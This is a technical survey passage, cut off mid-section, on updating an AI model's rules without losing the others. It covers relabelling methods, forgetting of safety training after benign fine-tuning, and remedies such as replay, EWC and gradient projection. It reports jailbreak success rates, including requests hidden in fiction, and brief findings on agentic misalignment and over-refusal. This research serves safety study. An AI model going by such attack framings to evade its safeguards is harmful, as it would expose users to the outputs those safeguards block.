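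Suppose a model had only two parameters and $g = (2, 1)$. Conflicts with gradients $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ would score 4, 1, 0 and −2. The algorithm in the ICML version of *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The preprint's algorithm kept the negative scores, which was a mistake for suppressed pairs because a negative weight reverses the loss and makes the prohibited answers more probable.

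The batch has a flaw that remains in the ICML version. About a third of it is suppressed pairs, and each needs a compliant answer as its new winner. The algorithm draws that answer at random from the compliant answers to all prompts, so a question about depression could be matched with a good answer about copyright. The target gradient would then partly reflect the mismatch.

### How well TRACE works

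Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built one dataset, SynthValueBench, to know exactly what the amendment changed. It has 20,000 training prompts and 10,000 test prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one answer that obeyed an old policy and one that violated it, and the researchers checked a sample of 500 pairs by hand.

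The old policy has four rules. The new policy keeps the rules on financial crime and intellectual property. It reverses the rule against personal attacks, so the model must give sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asks for it. It also tightens the rule on public health, so the model must refuse to discuss alternative medicine as well as to give specific medical advice.

The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs with 19 categories of harm. The dataset also served as the second test, where the new policy ranks the categories by severity, adds exceptions for contexts such as education and therapy, and requires answers to acknowledge uncertainty. In one published example, which closely resembles the mental-health illustration, the old model turned away a user with severe anxiety, while the updated one suggested breathing exercises, talking to friends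 and seeing a professional if the anxiety persisted.

The experiments compare TRACE with U2A, an unlearning method that only suppresses answers, and with models fully retrained by DPO on preferences that match the new policy. In the code that Sen Sharma and colleagues released with the ICML version, GPT-4o also supplies those preferences, so the retrained "gold standard" models aren't trained on fresh human labels. The table gives averages over the three models, except for the ICML agreement figures, which come from a table with no model or dataset listed. The general-ability rows are for PKU-SafeRLHF, and all figures are percentages.

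| Measure | Before the update | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy, preprint (SynthValueBench) | – | 100.0 | 70.2 | 54.7 |
| Agreement with the new policy, ICML version | – | 73.8 | 70.2 | 55.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.4 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
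| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Successful attacks, request hidden in fiction | – | 11.3 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Successful attacks, instruction not to refuse | – | 12.8 | 19.7 | 21.3 |

The score for full retraining changed the most between the versions. The preprint lists it as 100%, apparently because the retrained models define the target. TRACE closes 34% of the gap between U2A and full retraining by the preprint's figures, but 80% by the ICML figures. The project's website puts the share at 81.8%, but that number is the rate at which human raters preferred TRACE to U2A on PKU-SafeRLHF.

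A score of 73.8% is also a weak gold standard, because the fully retrained models still break the new policy in about a quarter of their answers. Both they and the TRACE models would fall well short of the 95% compliance suggested earlier for conflict cases, and their scores on those cases alone could be even lower.

GPT-4o sorts the pairs, supplies the labels for full retraining and scores the results, so the agreement score partly measures how well a model has learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the policy. To test the effect of sorting errors, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels. Agreement fell to 61.5% for TRACE and 62.4% for full retraining, both still above U2A with clean labels. Random flips are a mild test, though, because if GPT-4o consistently misread a clause, the same error would affect both the training data and the scoring and so go undetected.

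Human raters provide a more independent check. They preferred the fully retrained models to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on SynthValueBench, and preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% and 85.3%, respectively. The preprint describes TRACE as "nearly matching" full retraining, which is hard to reconcile with raters preferring the retrained models in more than two-thirds of comparisons.

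It is also unclear what these comparisons measured. The preprint describes training one model on the old policy and one on the new, then applying TRACE to the *new* model to move it back toward the old policy. Yet the raters had to choose the answer that best followed the new policy. If that description is correct, a successful update would have made TRACE lose the comparisons. The description may have the two policies reversed. The ICML version defines its agreement score as compliance with the new policy, which settles the question for that score, but it repeats the preprint's win rates over U2A unchanged.

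The claim that general ability suffers only negligibly doesn't hold for HellaSwag. Scores there fell 3.2 points, more than the reported uncertainty of about one point on each score, and the drop on SynthValueBench was 4.1 points. Both drops exceed the two-point limit suggested earlier. On PKU-SafeRLHF, MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed within their margins of error.

TRACE did worse on robustness. When an attacker hid a harmful request inside fiction, TRACE models failed 27.3% of the time, more than twice as often as fully retrained models and slightly more often than U2A models. A caption in the preprint nevertheless describes TRACE's resistance as "nearly indistinguishable" from that of full retraining.

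The best evidence for TRACE comes from tests that removed or changed its parts. Removing the sorting step and suppressing every answer lowered agreement on Llama-3.1-8B from 70.7% to 58.1%. Keeping the sorting but using equal weights gave 62.8%. Removing the retention term raised agreement slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the MMLU score by six points, so that term protects general ability while barely reducing agreement with the new policy.

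TRACE also did better than ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs. With 20,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.7% with TRACE and 52.2% with DPO. TRACE reached 55.9% with only 5,000 pairs. One likely reason is that the relabelling script leaves a pair in its old order when neither answer complies, so DPO learns to prefer one violation to another. If so, it is harder to explain why the fully retrained models, which also used DPO, scored 73.8%.

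Relabelling with TRACE requires the preference data used to teach the old rule, which a company fine-tuning another developer's model usually doesn't have. The slides describe the alternative, inferring the old policy from a sample of the model's answers, as too noisy to use.

### Training on reasoning about the rule

If the old data contains no right answers, the developer can generate training material from the amended text. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024, does this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer puts the relevant rule into a model's prompt and has the model reason about how the rule applies to a request. A judge given the rule's text discards poor examples. The developer then removes the rule from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to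 recall the rule when it isn't in the prompt. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a judge given the same text scores new answers.

After an amendment, the developer needs new reasoning but no new human labels, because the existing examples cite and apply the old rule. The model that generates the new examples must be able to follow the amended rule when the rule is in its prompt. If its old tendency is strong enough to override the prompt, the examples will contain the old behavior.

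Reasons may help a rule carry over to new situations. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this with the trivial rule of putting every final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics problems and then asked it about other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% after training on the same examples with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" in front.

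A control experiment complicates the explanation, because a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. They also trained a slightly newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to take animal suffering into account. Training on answers that gave ethical reasons produced more concern for animals on new prompts than training on answers that made the same recommendations for practical reasons. The model still answered programming questions normally. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* similarly suggests that teaching Claude principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two appears to work best.

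### Continued pretraining on policy documents

A developer can also train a model on the policy as a body of knowledge. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for agents that carry out business tasks under long rulebooks. Companies usually put the rulebook, which can run to 50,000 tokens, in the prompt. Liu and colleagues wanted the model to follow the rulebook when the prompt contained a short identifier in place of the full text.

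In this method, a language model first sorts the policy's provisions into facts, required behaviors, simple conditions and complex conditions. It then writes training material for each type. For facts, it writes paraphrases and question-and-answer pairs, and for required behaviors, it writes demonstrations. For a complex condition, such as an airline's rule on free baggage, it generates many example passengers and calculates the correct fee for each. The agent trains on all this text with the ordinary pretraining loss, which covers every token, and then fine-tunes on worked examples of complete tasks.

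The extra stage helped most when worked examples were scarce. On the most complex workflows, Qwen-2.5-32B completed 36% of tasks after training on the documents and 1,000 examples, and none after training on the examples alone. With 30,000 examples, it completed 85% with the documents and 52% without them. Qwen3-32B gained less, completing 47% with the extra stage and 36% without it, and remained below the 53% it achieved with the policy in its prompt. Each result comes from a single training run.

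In the more important test for an amendment, Liu and colleagues put a different policy in Qwen3-32B's prompt after training it on the original one. Without any policy training, the model completed 53% of tasks under the new prompt. The model fine-tuned on worked examples completed at most 2%, and the one also trained on the documents completed 5% to 8%. When the new prompt replaced only part of the policy, the fine-tuned model completed none of the tasks and the document-trained model completed 9% to 25%.

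The model fine-tuned on worked examples may have failed because it had memorized how to do the tasks and stopped using policy text at all, rather than because the old rules had become fixed. It also scored zero on questions about the policy it had just learned, which fits that explanation. In either case, a developer that has trained a policy into the weights can't rely on a new prompt to amend it, and will probably have to regenerate the affected material and train again. Alternatively, the developer could give the amended policy its own identifier and have a routing system choose which version applies. Liu and colleagues report that one model can learn several policies this way without losing performance, although the superseded version would remain in the weights.

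### Midtraining on a model specification

Specification midtraining also uses documents, but earlier in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train the model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches desired behavior. These include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The documents are meant to shape what the model learns from the example answers that come later.

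Li and colleagues report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if their midtraining documents discussed different specifications. They also report that midtraining on such documents substantially reduces agentic misalignment, which is harmful behavior by a model acting as an agent.

The first finding suggests that a developer could amend a rule by replacing the documents and keeping most of the example answers, as long as it removes any that contradict the new text. But because specification midtraining comes before fine-tuning, the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat all the training after it. The document stage itself can take fairly little compute. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes midtraining Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about compassion for animals with a rank-128 LoRA adapter.

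Whichever method a developer chooses, it matters which model writes the example answers. De la Fuente and Conmy ran general-ability tests on the models that Li and colleagues had released, which were versions of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on answers written by Claude, and found that the models had lost accuracy on GPQA. To isolate the cause, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on two rewrites of the same answers, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Qwen3.5-4B itself. The GPT-4.1 rewrites taught the intended trait more strongly, but the model's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy.

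Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, also lowered accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the trained model, lowered it only about as much as the trained model's own rewrites. For Qwen3-32B, de la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing in ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. Adding these only after training the new behavior also restored accuracy, but weakened that behavior.

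## Training on the new rule without losing the others

Once the training data is ready, the developer fine-tunes the model on it. In the toy model with two rules, fine-tuning on drug questions alone cut refusals on explosives from 95% to 50%. Real models lose earlier behavior too, but how much they lose varies widely, and sometimes the earlier behavior gets stronger.

### What a second round of preference training does to the first

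Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using a LoRA adapter throughout. The second stage used the model from the end of the first as its reference model. They took four pairs of objectives from public preference datasets and trained each pair in both orders. Two of the pairs combine helpfulness with harmlessness, but the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF give a much stronger training signal than those in HH-RLHF.

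They report two scores, both relative to the original model. The margin is $\beta$ times the bracketed term of the DPO loss, averaged over the test pairs, so the original model scores 0. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained model favors the better answer more strongly than the original did, and the original scores 50% by definition. The table shows how scores on the first objective changed when the model trained on the second.

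| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin of the first, before → after | Accuracy of the first, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
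| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed only 24% of the harmlessness margin. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF shows the same asymmetry. These results are weak evidence that tightening a rule endangers helpfulness more than loosening one endangers safety, because they come from one small model and one random seed, and the scores measure the probabilities of fixed answers, not what the model would write. The HH-RLHF objectives also never gave opposite labels to the same pair, which an amendment does on purpose.

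An average gain can hide losses on individual preference pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points. Large gains on a minority of pairs can raise the mean even when most pairs get worse. If six of ten pairs lose 1 point each and the other four gain 3 each, the mean rises by 0.6. When a model was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved, and the largest losses were among the pairs on which the model had been most confident. On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest confidence gained the most. A developer therefore can't assume that a firmly learned rule will be retained, and has to test each retained rule separately.

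Bhandari and colleagues also looked for the cause. If two objectives directly oppose each other, their gradients point in opposite directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to −1 and each step that reduces the new loss increases the old one. In all eight runs the cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The second stage also changed the adapter's weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the first-stage weights, so it didn't simply undo the first stage. Bhandari and colleagues think the cause is more likely to be gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of old examples.

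They call this evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, point out that cosines over billions of parameters are near zero anyway. The adapter here had 84 million weights, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of about 0.0001, so a steady −0.007 could still reflect real interference. Noise in small batches also pulls measured cosines toward zero. The objectives also conflicted in their effects, since harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness accuracy on HH-RLHF to 38%, from the original model's 50%.

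### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on data unrelated to safety can weaken its refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) credit a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues with showing that even benign data can shift a model toward harmful answers. In their own experiment, they first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on one ordinary task. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer as judged by another model, was 66.0% after school mathematics and 46.4% after programming, but only 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

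Newer models have the same weakness. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on four ordinary tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. The rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to an average of 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave models of 3 to 32 billion parameters safety training and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. The larger models kept more of their safety. The largest commercial models may therefore forget less, but none of these three papers tested one.

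Bach and colleagues trace much of the damage to a mismatch in format. A chat model tends to give long answers, so an example with a one-word answer produces a large gradient. In their tests, such examples moved the model away from its safety-trained behavior and toward the pretrained model's behavior. Training data for the mental-health amendment could do similar harm if its answers were unusually short, even if they all gave good advice.

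Most research on preventing these losses studies models that learn an unrelated task while their rules stay the same, so it is an inference that the remedies would work when a rule changes. The developer also has to make sure the remedy doesn't preserve the old rule along with the others.

One of Alssum and colleagues' tests is closer to amending a rule. They replaced 10% of the task data with harmful requests and compliant answers, so the new data contradicted the old rule. They wanted this data to have no effect, but a developer amending a rule wants the new data to change the model's behavior. A low number in the table's last column might therefore also mean that the method would resist an amendment.

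| Method | Attack success, mathematics data only | Mathematics score | Attack success, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | – |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% |

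### Replaying old examples

Replay, which mixes examples of earlier behavior into the new training data, is the simplest remedy and the first to try. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) investigated which examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, with and without examples from a public safety dataset, and used a reward model to rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

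The average score was 2.37 without safety examples and 1.48 with 150 random ones. It was 1.19 with 150 examples chosen so that each was a refusal of a harmful request and the set covered all categories of harm evenly. With 1,000 examples, how they were chosen hardly mattered, and the scores were 0.57 and 0.53. According to the abstract, 0.05% additional data reduces harm by 41%, but in the results that reduction takes 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

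DER also stores the old model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DER}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the store of old examples, $z$ contains the stored logits for prompt $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ contains the current ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The logits carry more information than the text of a refusal because they also record how likely the old model considered the alternatives. With 250 stored examples for 5,000 mathematics problems, DER cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 0.5%.

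But DER also increased unnecessary refusals. In the test with 10% harmful data, DER models refused 14.4% of safe prompts that look harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Many of the prompts that a loosened rule newly permits will look much like these.

Replay protects a repealed rule very effectively if the store still contains it. DER kept the attack success rate to 4.8% even when 30% of the new data was harmful. A developer who replayed the old mental-health refusals could expect replay to hinder the amendment in a similar way. The developer therefore needs to sort the stored answers, as TRACE does to form its retained set, keeping refusals to diagnose and removing bare referrals.

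Filtering may not be enough, because a few hundred refusals can teach a model to refuse harmful requests they don't mention, and could also lead it to refuse newly permitted prompts. To limit this, the developer can combine refusals of prompts just outside the new boundary with helpful answers to prompts just inside it, such as supportive advice to someone with mild anxiety.

### Penalizing changes in the answers

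A KL penalty adds the trained model's divergence from the reference model to the loss, as TRACE does for its retained pairs. It requires prompts on which to compare the two models and extra computation to run both, but no old answers.

In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, safety scores fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting point in KL divergence, which suggests that this divergence is linked to forgetting. But penalizing it barely helped in Bach and colleagues' tests. The attack success rate was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it for Qwen2.5, and 43.6% with it and 44.2% without it for Llama-3.1. For Qwen3, the rate was slightly higher with the penalty.

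One possible explanation is that a penalty calculated on the new task's prompts doesn't directly limit answers to harmful requests. This can't be the whole explanation, because LwF also uses only the new task's prompts, yet it reduced the attack success rate from 66.0% to 2.7%. LwF keeps the model's final internal activations, rather than its output probabilities, close to those of the old model. Its result is not entirely reliable, however. LwF's reported attack rates are identical to the decimal with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error, and with 20% harmful data the rate jumped to 55.6%.

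A KL penalty can also allow the wrong change, because it limits only the average divergence from the old model. Suppose the old model refuses 95% of the time on every prompt, and an amendment should reduce this to 5% on the 2% of prompts that are conflict cases. If the new model makes exactly this change, its divergence from the old model on the decision to refuse or answer is $0.9 \ln 19 \approx 2.65$ on each conflict case and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.053. A drop in refusals from 95% to about 86.5% on every prompt gives the same average. Both updates get the same penalty, although the first is what the developer wanted and the second damages every retained rule.

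For an amendment, the developer should therefore compute the KL penalty on prompts for retained rules and leave out the conflict cases. DPO's own loss still ties the model to the reference model, also on the conflict pairs, so the developer may need a smaller $\beta$ for those.

### Penalizing changes in the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier behavior. Its loss is

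$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the update, and $F_i$ is its estimated importance. The importance comes from the Fisher information, usually calculated as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the old answers with respect to that weight. If a small change in a weight would strongly affect those answers, moving it is expensive. The developer needs old examples to estimate $F_i$ once, but not during the fine-tuning itself.

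The toy model shows why it matters which examples the developer uses to estimate importance. The drug score is $w+a$ and the explosives score is $w+b$, and both start at 3. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the drug score to −3 while keeping the EWC penalty as small as possible. If the developer estimates importance from explosives questions alone, $a$ has zero importance and can fall by 6 without adding to the penalty. The shared weight $w$ doesn't move, and the model still refuses 95% of questions about explosives.

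If the developer also includes the old refusals on drug doses in the importance estimate, $a$ becomes as important as $b$, and $w$ becomes twice as important as either. The solution with the smallest penalty then lowers $a$ by 4 and $w$ by 2. The explosives score falls to 1, and the model refuses only 73% of those questions. Leaving the repealed rule out of the estimate protects the retained rule better, because training can then make the change in $a$, which doesn't affect the explosives score.

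In real networks, most weights probably serve many rules at once, and results for EWC are mixed. Alssum and colleagues found that it reduced the attack success rate only to 44.8% after mathematics training. After programming training, the rate was 8.7%, compared with 46.4% for plain fine-tuning, but the model's programming score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. In Bach and colleagues' tests, EWC halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5, to 17.4%. They write that it made Llama-3.1 less safe, but their main table shows a small improvement, from 44.2% to 40.2%. The rate rose only on HarmBench, a second set of attacks, from 27.8% to 31.0%.

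### Removing the harmful part of each step

Gradient projection changes the direction of an update. One version, average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), computes a gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ on the new data and a gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on a store of old examples. If their dot product is negative, a step on the new data would increase the old loss, so A-GEM replaces the new gradient with

$$\tilde{g} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

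Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of the new and old losses are $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −4 and $\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$ is 2, so the projected gradient is $\tilde{g} = (3,-1) + 2(-1,1) = (1,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step against $g_{\text{new}}$ would reduce the new loss by about 1.0 and increase the old loss by about 0.4. A step against $\tilde{g}$ leaves the old loss unchanged but reduces the new loss by only about 0.2. These changes are first-order approximations, which hold for small steps.

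If the old examples come from the repealed rule, then in the most extreme case the old gradient is the exact opposite of the new one, $(-3, 1)$. The same formula then gives a projected gradient of $(0, 0)$, so training makes no progress on the amendment. The reference examples must therefore come only from retained rules, and the developer has to check them against the amended text as carefully as the replay examples.

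A-GEM reduced the attack success rate after mathematics training to 0.9%, almost as low as DER did. This fits poorly with the near-perpendicular gradients that Bhandari and colleagues measured, because A-GEM's projection changes almost nothing when the two gradients are already at right angles. They studied preference training rather than training on example answers, but the A-GEM result is another reason not to rule out direct interference. When 10% of the data contradicted the old rule, the attack success rate with A-GEM rose to 16.6%.

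In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect several kinds of behavior at once. Their method, OGPSA, computes a reference gradient for each kind and builds a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those gradients. It then updates the model with $\tilde{g} = g - UU^\top g$, which removes the part of the new gradient $g$ that lies along any of the reference directions, whether that part would have helped or hurt the protected behaviors.

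Projection helped protect general ability during safety training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of following instructions fell from 64.3% to 57.3% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but only to 63.0% with projection. Projection also led to lower scores on two of the four safety tests, with 87.4% instead of 90.5% on one and 57.6% instead of 64.2% on the other. Between 100 and 200 examples per direction were enough. Training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes for fine-tuning with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

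A reference direction mainly protects the behavior in its own examples. After DPO, accuracy on short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. With a direction built from examples of helpful answers, accuracy was only 1.9%, compared with 3.2% for one built from truthfulness data. To protect behavioral rules, the developer would therefore need separate examples for each group of related rules. Each group adds a gradient computation every few steps, because the directions go out of date as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions only once, factual accuracy was no better than without projection.

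### Choosing training examples by their gradients

Bach and colleagues protect safety without any old data by leaving out the new examples most likely to damage it. For each batch, their algorithm discards examples with unusually high or low loss and measures the gradient length of each remaining example. It then trains on the 20% closest to the median length.

| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
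|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on fewer examples. Capping the size of every gradient also helped little, with a rate of 31.2% for Qwen2.5, which suggests that the benefit comes from the choice of examples. The method adds 51% to the computation. Selecting the examples with the *smallest* gradients was even safer, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

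If applied to the whole dataset, this filter could discard many of the examples that teach an amendment's new rule. The old model assigns a low probability to the new answer in a conflict case, so these examples tend to have a high loss and a large gradient. The developer can avoid discarding them by filtering only the ordinary data in the mix and keeping every conflict case. Writing the new answers in the model's usual style and length also removes the mismatch in format, so the remaining gradient comes mostly from the change in the rule.

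### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy training takes this idea further by having the model learn from its own answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt. The developer needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers.

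On-policy training plausibly causes less forgetting because the model shifts probability among answers it already gives instead of imitating text in an unfamiliar style, so it may end up closer to the old model. This fits experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy, in which training a model on its own rewrites of the example answers preserved more of its accuracy than training it on another model's rewrites. But they used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and they measured general ability rather than whether the model kept its other rules. On-policy training can also still cause forgetting. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make safety-trained models more helpful, some became less safe.

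On-policy training is weak at replacing a strong old rule, which by default stays in place even if no term in the loss protects it. Suppose the model refuses a newly permitted request 95% of the time and writes eight answers per prompt. In 66% of these groups of eight, every answer is a refusal. If the reward depends only on compliance with the new rule, all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a refusal rate of 99%, this happens in 92% of the groups.

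To get the model to comply sometimes, the developer could start with a short round of fine-tuning on compliant answers. Alternatively, it could put the new rule in the prompt while the model generates answers and remove it for training, as deliberative alignment does. Once the model sometimes complies without the rule in its prompt, ordinary on-policy training can reinforce those answers.

### Making behavior robust before the next update

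Sabbaghi and colleagues start even earlier, by training the original model so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), considers every model within a certain average KL divergence of the current one and maximizes the lowest reward that any of them would get. With the usual KL penalty left out, this comes to maximizing

$$J_\lambda = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

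where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8 on a prompt, while another earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.32. FRPO favors the consistent model because a small later shift toward the bad answers would do the other one more harm.

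The clearest result is in mathematics, where a model trained with GRPO and one trained with FRPO each solved 73.0% of a set of problems. After fine-tuning on programming, the two were equally good at programming, but the GRPO model solved 42.3% of the math problems and the FRPO model 64.5%. FRPO also preserved more refusals after fine-tuning on instructions and mathematics. It needs no additional computation or old data at the time of the update, but it can't help a developer whose model has already had ordinary training.

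FRPO doesn't depend on what the later data contains, so it could also make a rule harder to repeal. A developer might use it for hard rules, such as the ban on helping with explosives, and use ordinary training for defaults it expects to amend. This split is possible in principle because the objective treats each prompt separately, but the developer would have to predict which rules will change.

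### Guarantees that bound the update

All of these remedies leave the developer to find out by testing whether the retained rules survived. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee it in advance. They look for a connected region $T$ of possible weight settings that contains the current model and in which every setting satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for all } \theta' \in T$$

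Here $\phi$ measures failure on the behavior the developer wants to preserve, for example as one minus accuracy, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer can then train with any method and data. If the resulting weights lie outside the region, an algorithm moves them to the nearest point inside it.

The simplest region is a box, with an allowed interval for each weight. If the interval for one weight runs from −0.2 to 0.5 and training sets that weight to 0.7, the algorithm changes it to 0.5. If several earlier tasks each have their own region, the updated weights have to stay where all the regions overlap. A region that contains only the current weights would satisfy the definition but allow no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region they can certify. They can also steer the search toward weights that matter less for the old behavior.

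The method needs test data for the behavior it protects, and because that data is only a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of input that the sample represents, so it wouldn't rule out a new jailbreak. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying hate speech, where each input has a correct label. Certifying a rule for a chat model would be much harder, because $\phi$ would have to measure whether free text complies, and the bound would have to hold for every setting in the region of the model's billions of weights.

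The specification must exclude the repealed rule. If $\phi$ counted departures from that rule as failures and $\delta$ were small, every model in the certified region would still follow it, so no permitted update could make the amendment.

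## Editing the weights directly

Model editing uses one or a few examples to change a small part of the network that the developer chooses beforehand. Fine-tuning uses many examples and lets the training algorithm determine which weights to change. Researchers developed model editing to correct facts, and the best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), shows why rules are harder to edit than facts.

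### How ROME changes one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has a feed-forward block whose last step multiplies a vector by a weight matrix $W$. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats this multiplication as a memory in which the incoming vector $k$ is a key and the outgoing vector $Wk$ is the value stored under it. At the last token of "The Space Needle", the key represents the Space Needle and the value carries information about it, including its city.

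To make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", the developer goes through four steps:

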